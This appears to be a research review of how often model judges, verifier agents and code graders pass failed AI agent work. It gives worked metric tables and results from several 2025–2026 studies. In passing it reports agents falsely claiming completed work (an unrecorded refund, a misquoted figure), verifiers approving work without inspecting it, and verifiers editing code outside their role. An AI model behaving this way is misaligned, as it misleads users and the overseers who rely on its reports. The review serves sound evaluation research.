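# Verifier false-accept rates in agent evaluation: why a model checking another model's work can pass incorrect solutions

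## What is a false accept, and how is its rate measured?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, such as by editing files, clicking through web pages or calling a company's booking system. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and a verifier marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The verifier is often itself a language model, because human checking is slow and expensive and many tasks have no simple test for success. A false accept occurs when a verifier passes incorrect work. Its false-accept rate is the share of incorrect work that it passes.

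*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, although the airline's database has no record of the refund. An evaluator can check such an attempt against its trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and observations, and against the environment state, which is the database as the agent left it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, illustrates the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

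Three kinds of verifier could check the refund. One is a model judge, a language model prompted to read all or part of the trajectory and give a verdict. It would read a confident closing message and might well pass the run unless it detected that no refund had gone through.

A verifier agent checks the work of a team of agents, and its approval ends the task. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), such teams have a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that does the work, and a verifier that reads the requirements and the executor's evidence before issuing the final verdict. In the refund example, the verifier agent would decide whether the team may close the ticket.

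A code grader is a program. For a refund task, Anthropic's guide sketches one that checks the environment for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, so confident wording in the reply has no effect on the result. τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani studied, also checks the environment, scoring a run 1 if the final state matches the task specification and 0 otherwise.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

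To test a verifier, researchers need a reference label for each run, which is a second verdict they are prepared to treat as true. Suppose an agent attempts 100 refund tasks and gets 80 right, and a model judge then checks all 100.

| | Reference label: correct (80 runs) | Reference label: failed (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run (86) | 76 correct accepts | 10 false accepts |
| Judge fails the run (14) | 4 false rejects | 10 correct rejects |

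The usual measures all come from these four counts. The last column below shows the same measures for a weaker agent that gets only 20 of 100 tasks right. The judge still passes the same share of correct runs (19 of 20) and of failed runs (40 of 80).

| Measure | Definition | Agent right 80 times in 100 | Agent right 20 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | false accepts ÷ all failed runs | 10/20 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% |
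| False-reject rate | false rejects ÷ all correct runs | 4/80 = 5% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Recall | correct accepts ÷ all correct runs | 76/80 = 95% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Precision | correct accepts ÷ all passed runs | 76/86 = 88% | 19/59 = 32% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all runs | 86/100 = 86% | 59/100 = 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and (1 − false-accept rate) | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.51 | 0.26 |

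Kappa adjusts the agreement rate for chance. In the first set, the judge passes 86% of runs, and 80% are labeled as passes in the reference. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on a pass 0.86 × 0.80 = 68.8% of the time and on a fail 0.14 × 0.20 = 2.8% of the time, for a total of 71.6%. Actual agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716) = 0.51.

The judge in the first set passes half of all failed work, yet has 95% recall, 88% precision and 86% accuracy. Recall doesn't reflect these false accepts because it is calculated only from correct runs. Accuracy reflects them weakly. If *s* is the agent's success rate, accuracy equals *s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × (1 − false-accept rate), so when *s* is 0.8, failed runs carry only a fifth of the weight. A judge that passed everything unread would score 80% accuracy and 100% recall here, but its balanced accuracy of 50% and kappa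 of 0 would reveal the problem. Real verifiers show the same pattern. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that a verifier can have about 97% recall and 70% accuracy while passing roughly half of the failures.

The ten false accepts are 10% of all runs, 12% of the runs that the judge passed, and 50% of the runs that actually failed. Only the last figure is the false-accept rate. The 12% figure is 1 minus precision, which shows how far to trust a pass from the judge.

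How far a judge's pass can be trusted depends on the agent as well as the judge. A weaker agent produces more failed runs and fewer correct ones, so at the same false-accept rate, a larger share of the accepted runs are wrong. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested one judge, which saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, on two benchmarks of desktop tasks. On OSWorld, where the agent succeeded 44.3% of the time, the judge had a false-accept rate of 27.9% and a precision (the share of accepted runs that were correct) of 68.2%. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time. The judge's false-accept rate there was slightly lower, at 24.8%, but its precision fell to 42.9%. The judge also accepted less of the correct work on ScienceBoard (60% against 75%), but this explains little of the drop. With its OSWorld error rates, its precision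 on ScienceBoard would still have been only about 46%.

The false-accept rate may or may not change with the agent's success rate, depending on how the agent fails. A verifier can easily reject a run that gets stuck on an error page, but it has more trouble with one that buys almost the right phone case. Andrade and colleagues therefore warn that weak agents and buggy environments can make a verifier look better than it is. Strong agents leave few failures to count, so the false-accept rate is often least certain where accuracy looks best. If a verifier accepts 10 of 20 failed runs, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its false-accept rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

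*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between judges because it does not change with the proportion of correct runs. Kappa does, and in the table it falls by half although the judge's error rates stay the same. The recommendation seems right, but balanced accuracy is still an average. A judge that passes 50% of failed work and rejects 5% of correct work scores 72.5%, the same as one that passes 5% of failed work and rejects 50% of correct work. The first judge makes most agents look better than they are, while the second makes most look worse.

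Single summary figures hide this difference in practice too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges against expert labels on 140 web runs. The WebVoyager judge running on GPT-5.2 and WebJudge running on o4-mini had nearly equal kappas (0.43 and 0.44) and accuracies (70% and 72%). But the WebVoyager judge passed 10% of the failed runs and rejected 44% of the correct ones, while WebJudge passed 22% of the failed runs and rejected 33% of the correct ones.

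A verifier that rejects every solution has a false-accept rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the false-reject rate. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code graders and found that some of the graders rejected every solution. On tasks about environment state, the graders that GPT-5.6-sol wrote accepted none of the deliberately deceptive solutions, but only 23.0% of the correct ones.

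Abstentions can produce a milder version of the same effect. The VeriCUA verifier can abstain, and Sun and colleagues count each abstention as a fail, which can raise the false-reject rate but cannot add a false accept. On OSWorld the verifier reached a verdict on 78% of runs, so abstentions may account for part of its low false-accept rate of 13.9%.

### Where reference labels come from

Errors in the reference labels cause errors in all of these rates. The labels come from human experts, a trusted code grader, or faults that researchers plant in correct runs.

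Experts sometimes overlook an agent's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge 106 web runs, with at least two people on each. The annotators first worked without the output of the team's own verifier, then saw its verdict and scores. They reversed 16.6% of their judgements about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier's output pointed to a mistake they had overlooked. Some may have deferred to a persuasive argument, but a long series of screenshots is easy to misread. If annotators overlook a failure and a judge passes the same run, the false accept is recorded as a correct accept, which biases the measured false-accept rate downward.

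Experts can also differ over standards. AgentRewardBench is a collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8 under their own guidelines. They call this a false positive rate of about 0.27, but they divide by the number of runs marked successful, so the figure is 1 minus precision rather than a false-accept rate.

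Code graders give the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. On OSWorld, the VeriCUA verifier accepted 28 of the roughly 201 runs that the benchmark's official grader had failed, which gives the published false-accept rate of 13.9%. The grader had failed about 18 of those 28 runs in error. Counting those 18 as correct leaves about 10 false accepts out of about 183 incorrect runs, or between 5% and 6%. This figure is still rough, because it corrects the grader's errors only on runs that the grader failed and the verifier accepted.

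Such errors are common enough that careful researchers audit the grader first. Andrade and colleagues fixed parsing bugs and mismatched requirements in the graders of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, before using its labels. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their 267 initial tasks after confirming defects in the original graders. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

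When researchers plant the faults themselves, they know which runs are faulty, so nobody has to judge the runs afterwards. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that correctly handles refund requests at a simulated support desk, then created each faulty run by making one edit to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding an unauthorised amount. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones.

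Each faulty run also has a clean original, and comparing a judge's verdicts on the two helps show whether it is detecting the fault. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, the edit left the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type, and it flagged their clean originals exactly as often. Its lowest false-accept rate on these types, 24%, therefore reflects how often it rejects runs whether or not they are faulty, and shows no ability to detect faults.

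Planted faults can be unrealistic. Mohammadi also let a language model run the same desk for 60 episodes, and an automatic check marked 13 as faulty. All 13 had the same type of fault, stopping too early, although the check could not recognise two of the six planted types. A false-accept rate measured on planted faults applies to the mix of faults the researcher chose, and an agent's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The labels can also be wrong if an edit doesn't change the run as intended. To guard against this, Yin and colleagues ran the original grader on all 4,993 test solutions they had constructed and investigated each disagreement with the intended label.

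### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Kim and colleagues use the term "false-accept rate", but many papers call the same quantity the false positive rate. The two terms are equivalent only if "positive" means a successful run. Sun and colleagues define it this way, so a false positive in their tables is a failed run that the verifier passed.

Mohammadi's judges look for faults, so a positive is a flag, and a false positive is a *correct* run that the judge flagged. The judge given only the request and the reply flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. That 33% is its false-reject rate, though a reader who came from the VeriCUA paper might mistake it for the false-accept rate. The judge caught 61% of the planted faults, so its false-accept rate is 39%. The abbreviation FAR is also ambiguous, because Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use it for "false alarm rate",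 the chance of flagging a successful run.

The meanings of recall and precision depend on which class is called "positive". In Mohammadi's usage, recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge catches, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty. Precision in this sense can be very low even for a judge that seems tolerable. Mohammadi calculates that if only 5% of runs were faulty, just 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be right. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa stay the same whichever class is called positive. For the other measures, the denominator shows which error is being counted. A false-accept rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, and a false-reject rate is the share of correct runs that it rejects.

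## How often does a verifier agent approve its teammate's failed work?

Kim and colleagues found that verifier agents approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the code grader in TeamBench, a benchmark that splits work between a planner, an executor and a verifier. The 95% confidence interval was 45.9% to 52.9%. Other studies from 2026 report rates from 35% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the tasks and what the verifier can inspect.

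### How TeamBench separates the roles

TeamBench has 851 task templates. Most are bug fixes from public code repositories, and the rest cover areas such as data engineering and incident response. The planner reads the full specification but cannot touch the files. The executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief, so it depends on the planner for the details. The verifier reads the specification, the finished files and the executor's test logs, then records a pass or a fail. It cannot change the work or run commands, so it cannot run tests itself.

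Many multi-agent systems set these boundaries in the prompt, and agents can ignore them. TeamBench runs each role in its own container, an isolated environment with only the folders that role may use. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in about 150 runs each. Pass rates were similar (40.5% with containers and 42.7% with prompts alone), but verifiers restricted only by a prompt tried to edit the executor's code 3.6 times as often.

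The reference label comes from a script that runs a set of checks on the final files. The partial score is the share of checks that the files satisfy, and a submission passes only if it satisfies all of them. A submission that satisfies nine out of ten checks has therefore failed, and approving it is a false accept. This standard is strict, but it matches the verifier's instructions, which are to pass a submission only when it satisfies every requirement.

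### The verdicts of 27 teams

To compare verifiers, Kim and colleagues took one small model from each of three providers and tried every assignment of the three models to the three roles, which gave 27 teams. Each team attempted three versions of each of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with both a verdict and a grader score. The counts below are theirs, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

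| Verifier | Correct, passed | Failed, passed | Correct, rejected | Failed, rejected | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini (553 runs) | 117 | 157 | 4 | 275 | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (331) | 98 | 140 | 0 | 93 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (199) | 70 | 87 | 16 | 26 | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| All (1,083) | 285 | 384 | 20 | 394 | 49.4% | 6.6% |

The 49.4% is a share of the 778 failed runs, not of all 1,083 verdicts. Of all 1,083 runs, the verifiers passed 669 (62%), while the grader passed 305 (28%). Scoring these teams by their own verifiers' approvals would have given more than twice the true success rate. Only 43% of the approved submissions were correct.

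Overall, the verifiers agreed with the grader 63% of the time. Rejecting everything would have produced 72% agreement, because most submissions were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst verifier, with a balanced accuracy of 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking the verifiers by precision alone would have put it first, with 45% of its approvals correct, slightly more than for either of the other models. Its precision was higher because the grader passed 43% of the runs Gemini judged, compared with 22% of the runs GPT-5.4 Mini judged.

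The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the runs as independent. All of them come from 25 tasks, and one misleading task could appear up to 81 times. Kim and colleagues also caution that the pooled rate describes their mixture of teams and not any single model.

### Missing verdicts and imperfect graders

The other 942 runs have no usable verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or verifier turns that never finished. Each model served as verifier in 675 runs, but verdicts are available for 82% of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs, 49% of Haiku's and only 29% of Gemini's. The pooled rate is therefore weighted towards GPT-5.4 Mini, the most discriminating of the three verifiers. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is 58%.

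Kim and colleagues also calculate the false-accept rate with every missing verdict counted as a rejection, which lowers it from 49.4% to 22.3%. The number of false accepts stays at 384, but the denominator grows from 778 to 1,720 because it now includes 942 submissions that the verifier never judged. This treats all 942 as failed work and credits the verifier with rejecting them. The lower rate is useful for estimating how often a team would release failed work if it required an explicit pass, but 49.4% is the relevant figure for the quality of the verifier's judgement.

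Some apparent false accepts may be grader errors, as most were in the OSWorld test of VeriCUA. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 tasks on their leaderboard and kept 57. In most cases, they kept a task if at least one submission had passed its grader and different models got different results on it. They also tested whether the graders could detect small bugs planted in correct solutions, but could do this for only nine tasks. On the audited tasks, the false-accept rate was 38.7%.

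That drop of nearly 11 points suggests that bad graders explain part of the headline figure. The graders may not account for the whole drop, because keeping only tasks that some model has solved also changes which failures the verifiers review. Human experts also did not check each task, so even the 38.7% depends on graders that might be wrong.

Another part of the audit suggests that a model's leniency can vary between settings. Kim and colleagues asked the same three models to judge 285 runs from outside the team, using the specification and a summary of the files. With the grader's verdict hidden, Gemini 3 Flash still passed 53% of the runs, while the grader passed 14%. But Haiku passed only 11% and agreed with the grader on 82%. These figures imply that Haiku accepted about 8% of the failed runs and rejected about three quarters of the correct ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's figures were similar.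 As a team member, Haiku had rejected no correct work. The runs and the evidence differed between the two experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### What the wrong approvals look like

Kim and colleagues describe three patterns. In the simplest, the verifier approves the work in a single line, with no sign of having inspected it. In what they call an echo verdict, the verifier, without checking the work, argues that it is complete, in effect repeating the executor's claim. In the third, the verifier starts rewriting the code instead of judging it. A verifier that fixes a bug and then approves the result is no longer independent, because it is assessing its own work.

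*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces verifiers' mistaken approvals back to the original errors. In all 44 runs that the study labels "incorrect verification", the verifier approved something without properly checking it. Sixteen of these runs began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. In the other six, information was corrupted as one agent handed it to another. An instruction to "check the work" doesn't tell the verifier how to catch a fabrication or a defective brief. The first requires tracing where a claimed fact came from, and the second requires asking whether the team is working on the task the user wanted.

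*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. These figures cover every agent in the system, so they are not a false-accept rate for verifiers, but they suggest that many false accepts could have been avoided with the information available.

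### Would the team do better without a verifier?

In an ablation, Kim and colleagues repeated the tasks without the verifier, which raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points.

A verifier's objections can lower the score by sending the executor back to work. In one task, based on a real bug in the web framework Django, the executor had a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor's rework broke one of the original tests. The full team scored 0.25 on this task, compared with 0.33 for the team without a verifier. Objections can also raise the score. On a project that combined three programming languages, the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team went on to score 1.00, compared with 0.45 for a single agent with full access.

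The 5.5-point result may not generalise, because the ablation used Gemini 3 Flash, the worst of the three verifiers on both kinds of error. The result is also fragile. A chart on the TeamBench project website covers 147 tasks rather than the paper's 155, and it shows teams with and without a verifier tied at 0.592.

The project's leaderboard is a broader test, covering 13 models on 90 tasks. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate for seven models, raised it for five and left one unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 27.8% to 34.4%. Most of these differences amount to a handful of tasks. Haiku 4.5 fell from 28.9% to 1.1%, but it scored 31.1% when it worked alone from the short brief, so the drop looks more like a procedural fault than a real loss of quality.

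Better verifiers may help teams slightly. Averaging the pass rates that TeamBench lists for its 27 teams gives 19.3% for teams with GPT-5.4 Mini as verifier, 17.3% with Haiku and 15.9% with Gemini. Teams whose verifiers had lower false-accept rates therefore passed more often on average, but the differences are small.

The design also limited what a verifier could contribute. The verifier could not run the tests, so it had to trust logs that the executor had produced. The partial score depends only on the final files, so correctly refusing to release a bad submission does not raise the score, even though this is the main reason to have a verifier. The ablation supports the narrower conclusion that feedback from a weak, read-only verifier did not reliably improve the work.

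### People in the verifier's role

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 people on 21 of the tasks. One person worked alone in 12 sessions, three people took the three roles in 11, and one person acted as verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor in 17.

For people paired with AI agents, the median session lasted three minutes and involved two recorded actions. They approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, but the grader passed only four submissions. At least 12 of the 13 failed submissions were therefore approved, a higher false-accept rate than any of the three models had. The all-human teams took longer, a median of 26 minutes, but their verifiers approved all 11 submissions and the grader passed none.

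These numbers probably make people look worse than they were. The researchers graded the sessions afterwards by replaying the final files, but they could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so some "failed" work may have been correct. Many submissions were close to passing, with a mean partial score of 0.79 in the sessions with AI agents. The sample is also very small, and the study's rules exclude AI-paired sessions of under five minutes from outcome comparisons, which removes more than half of the AI-paired sessions.

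Only 4 of 32 survey responses from members of the human teams listed missed verification among the main causes of failure, compared with 17 for time pressure. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the 49% rate for AI verifiers, but a survey is a poor way to count missed mistakes because people who overlook a mistake usually don't know it. The regraded sessions provide no evidence that people were more careful than the models.

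### A verifier that reads only the end of the conversation

A simpler verifier had a lower false-accept rate on customer-service tasks. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied harnesses, the software around a model that supplies plans, organises its tools and checks its work. They tested six models on retail tasks from τ²-bench. After each run, the same model read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether to accept the result. It could not access the database during this check, and its verdict came too late for any mistakes to be fixed.

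This verifier rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. It did not review six other failed runs because they never reached a claim of completion. The remaining 48 were false accepts, which is 35% of all failed runs and 37% of the failed runs it reviewed. Zhang and colleagues report a lower "false-pass rate" of 21% because they divide the same 48 by all 229 runs.

The check was worth adding because it raised the share of correct runs from 41% of those that claimed completion to 61% of those it accepted, at an added cost of less than one cent per run. But it isn't clearly a better judge than TeamBench's verifiers. It accepted a smaller share of failed work than they did, but it also rejected 17% of correct work, compared with their 6.6%. Its balanced accuracy on the runs it reviewed was 73%, compared with their 72%. On a small set of airline tasks, a verifier of the same design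 rejected 25 of 41 failed runs, the same proportion as in retail, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

The models differ widely around the retail average. The counts in this table come from the success and false-pass rates that Zhang and colleagues report for each model.

| Model checking its own work | Agent's success rate | Failed runs | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 40% | 6 | 0 (0%) |
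| Qwen Turbo | 12% | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| GLM-4 Flash | 8% | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| GLM-4 Air | 50% | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 18 | 14 (78%) |

The two best-performing models passed most of their own failures, while the two weakest passed few. Capable agents may fail in subtler ways, or weak models may reject almost anything, including correct work. Each model checked only its own work, so the data can't show which explanation is right. The pooled false-accept rate of 35% is low partly because the two weakest agents produced more than half of the failed runs. Anyone deploying a strong agent with this kind of self-check should expect a higher rate.

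### Newer models as code reviewers

Both studies tested models that are small or several months old. The most recent measurements, from November 2026, come from models reviewing code, which is similar to the verifier's job in TeamBench except that the models don't work in a team.

These results don't show that newer models have solved the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten reviewers, each on a sample of about 1,090. Six appear below, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

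| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest false-accept rate, but it rejected 58.4% of correct work and 59.6% of wrong work, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Opus 5.5 accepted nearly twice as much wrong work as GPT-6 Astra, but it was still the best of the six verifiers at distinguishing correct work from wrong work.

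Opus 5.5 did better in another study. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django. The wrong patches had passed the benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low reasoning effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku 5.5's rate fell from 78% to 51%. Sonnet 5.5's fell from 65% to 49%, but that difference was too uncertain to count as established.

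The extra effort seems to have made the reviews better as well as stricter, since most rejections named the actual defect and Shen and colleagues found more such rejections at higher effort. But these cases were unusually hard, because patches that failed the ordinary tests had already been removed and the reviewers saw only the mistakes those tests had missed. A verifier that runs after a test suite faces the same selection, so its false-accept rate may be much higher there than on a mixture that includes obvious failures.

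## How often do model judges pass failed web and computer tasks?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, model judges passed between 2% and 60% of failed web runs. Much of that spread comes from how strict the judges were, and some from how strict the human labellers were. Web tasks are hard to check because they often leave nothing to test afterwards. When an agent has reserved a table or looked up a price on a live website, the main evidence is a long series of screenshots.

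### What the WebVoyager and WebJudge judges read

WebVoyager is a widely used benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Its judge gets the task, the agent's screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returns a verdict. By default, it gets only the last 30 screenshots of a run. It doesn't get the list of actions, so it has to infer from the screenshots what the agent clicked or typed.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge as an alternative. It works in three steps:

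1. A model reads the task and lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and discards those below a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and gives a verdict.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't return one and because agents often make false claims in it. Rosset and colleagues say in one place that WebJudge keeps at most 5 screenshots, and in another that it keeps about 30 to 50.

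A judge that never reads the agent's answer can't catch a mistake that appears only there. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the agent opened the right research paper, which reported an improvement of 2.8%, but told the user it was 6.2%. The screenshots from such a run look fine.

Both judges did well in early tests. The WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4V, agreed with human verdicts on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. Xue and colleagues report about 85% agreement for WebJudge. But an agreement rate is a poor measure of how much failed work a judge passes.

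### AgentRewardBench: no judge above 70% precision

The 1,302 expert-labelled web runs mentioned earlier come from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025). Agents based on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks, and six experts who research web agents labelled the runs. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs and kept the rest for development.

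The judges' precision ranged from 52.5% for NNetNav, an existing judge, to 69.8% for GPT-4o reading the agent's steps and an accessibility tree (a text description) of the final page.

When Lù and colleagues conclude that 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked as successful, they are counting only the runs that the judge passed. The false-accept rate, the share of failed runs that a judge passes, is lower. The published success rates imply 295 correct runs and 811 failed ones, which puts the judges' false-accept rates at 12% to 27%. The GPT-4o judge passed 106 of the 811 failed runs, or 13%.

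The average hides large differences between benchmarks. These counts for the GPT-4o judge follow from its published precision and recall.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | False accepts | False-accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (open web research) | 100 | 2 | 2% | 78% |
| WorkArena++ (multi-step office tasks) | 296 | 17 | 6% | 63% |
| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 27 | 2 | 7% | 95% |
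| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 197 | 40 | 20% | 63% |
| WebArena (shopping, forums, maps and others) | 191 | 45 | 24% | 70% |

The judge had the same precision on WorkArena++ and VisualWebArena, although it passed more than three times as large a share of failed runs on VisualWebArena. Its precision on WorkArena++ was low because the agents rarely succeeded there and the judge rejected 44% of the successful runs.

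Many of the failures were probably easy to spot. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs in the full collection that exceeded their step budget. Of these, 663 failed, which is 70% of all the failures in AgentRewardBench. If the GPT-4o judge rejected every failed run that ran out of steps, its 106 false accepts would have come from only about 240 other failures, a rate of roughly 44%. The true rate for runs that the agent chose to end is between 13% and 44%. This rate matters more for current agents, which finish more of their tasks.

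### The November 2026 retest

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had newer models judge 292 of the same test runs. Four generative judges reached 77% to 89% precision, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. The published percentages fit 92 correct runs and 200 failed ones. With that split, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 4 of the failed runs (2%) and rejected 60 of the correct ones (65%). GPT-5.6 without reasoning passed the most failed runs, 17 (8.5%), and rejected 34 correct ones (37%).

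Model judges can therefore exceed 70% precision, but the retest doesn't show that they have become better at telling correct runs from failed ones. If the 2025 GPT-4o results are reweighted to a similar mix of tasks, that judge passes about 16% of failed runs and rejects about 16% of correct ones. This gives it a balanced accuracy of about 84%, compared with 66% to 79% for the four newer judges.

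These results don't show that judges have become worse either, because the two tests differed in several ways. Subramanian cut the page text to 12,000 characters and the agent's reasoning at each step to 400, and told the generative judges to give no rationale. In the 2025 test, the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A cautious judge may well reject a run if the part of the page confirming success has been cut, which would produce this pattern of few false accepts and many false rejects.

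The retest also used no screenshots, but this probably matters less. The 2025 GPT-4o judge in the comparison didn't have them either. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a screenshot, page text, both or neither, its precision stayed between 61% and 65%.

The results depend heavily on the passing threshold. Each of Subramanian's judges gave a probability of success, and a run passed at 0.5 or above. The study also reports AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct run a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933 and even Haiku scored 0.874, so Haiku ranked the runs fairly well but was too strict at 0.5.

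Kev-4B, a small model that outputs probabilities without writing any text, had 65% precision and 88% recall at a threshold of 0.5, close to one of the Qwen2.5-VL judges of 2025 (64% and 90%). Raising the threshold until Kev-4B's precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning reduced its recall to 29%.

Comparing recall at the same false-accept rate gives better evidence of improvement than the retest. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this on AgentRewardBench for its own judge, SeekJudge-9B, which gives each run a score. SeekJudge-9B had 70% recall against 54% for CUAJudge, an existing judge, at CUAJudge's false-accept rate. It had 80% against 72% for World-State-Model, another existing judge, at that judge's rate. These results slightly favor SeekJudge-9B because its threshold was fitted to each comparison after the results were known.

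All of these judges checked agents from early 2025. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges passed more of the failed code patches when a more capable agent had written them, even on the same tasks. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with a different family of coding agents. If the pattern holds for web tasks too, AgentRewardBench understates how much of a current agent's failed work a judge would pass.

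### Newer models in the older judges

CUAVerifierBench, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, shows more directly how a newer model affects a judge. They ran the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge with the judges' original models, then with GPT-5.2, keeping the prompts and screenshot selection the same.

The benchmark has two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. Outside annotators labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' set of 300 tasks on live websites. The outside annotators first practised on 10 runs with known answers, and an extra annotator settled any ties.

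The annotators gave separate labels for process and outcome. If a login wall stops an agent that did everything right, the agent gets credit for process but fails on outcome, because the user still doesn't have what they asked for. The rates below use the outcome labels.

On the 140 runs, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o passed 45% of failed work and rejected 24% of correct work. With GPT-5.2, it passed 10% of failed work and rejected 44% of correct work. The reported accuracies imply that about 59 runs had failed, so false accepts fell from about 27 to 6. The 95% confidence intervals for the false-accept rate are roughly 34% to 58% with GPT-4o and 5% to 21% with GPT-5.2, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

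Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2 also lowered WebJudge's false-accept rate from 22% to 7% and raised its false-reject rate from 33% to 57%.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a stronger model brings only modest improvement. That seems right for WebJudge, which mostly became stricter. Its balanced accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68% on the first set and from 74% to 72.5% on the second. One possible reason is that a stricter model checks whether the user received the requested information, but WebJudge never shows it the final answer.

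The conclusion is too harsh on the WebVoyager judge. Its balanced accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73% on the first set. On the second, its false-accept rate fell from 60% to 28%, while its false-reject rate rose from 12% to 18%. Only about 17 of those 106 runs were correct, so the judge rejected just one more correct run than before.

Even the better results are well below what early tests suggested. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with the labels on only 64% of the Online-Mind2Web runs, while Xue and colleagues had found about 85% agreement on the same benchmark. Their figure covers six agents, but the 64% figure covers a single agent that failed five runs in six, so it mostly reflects the judge's false-accept rate.

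There is less evidence on desktop software. When Sun and colleagues gave a judge only the final screenshot, it passed about a quarter of failed runs on each of their two desktop benchmarks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks. The 25 disagreements could be any mix of false accepts and false rejects.

### How reliable are the human labels?

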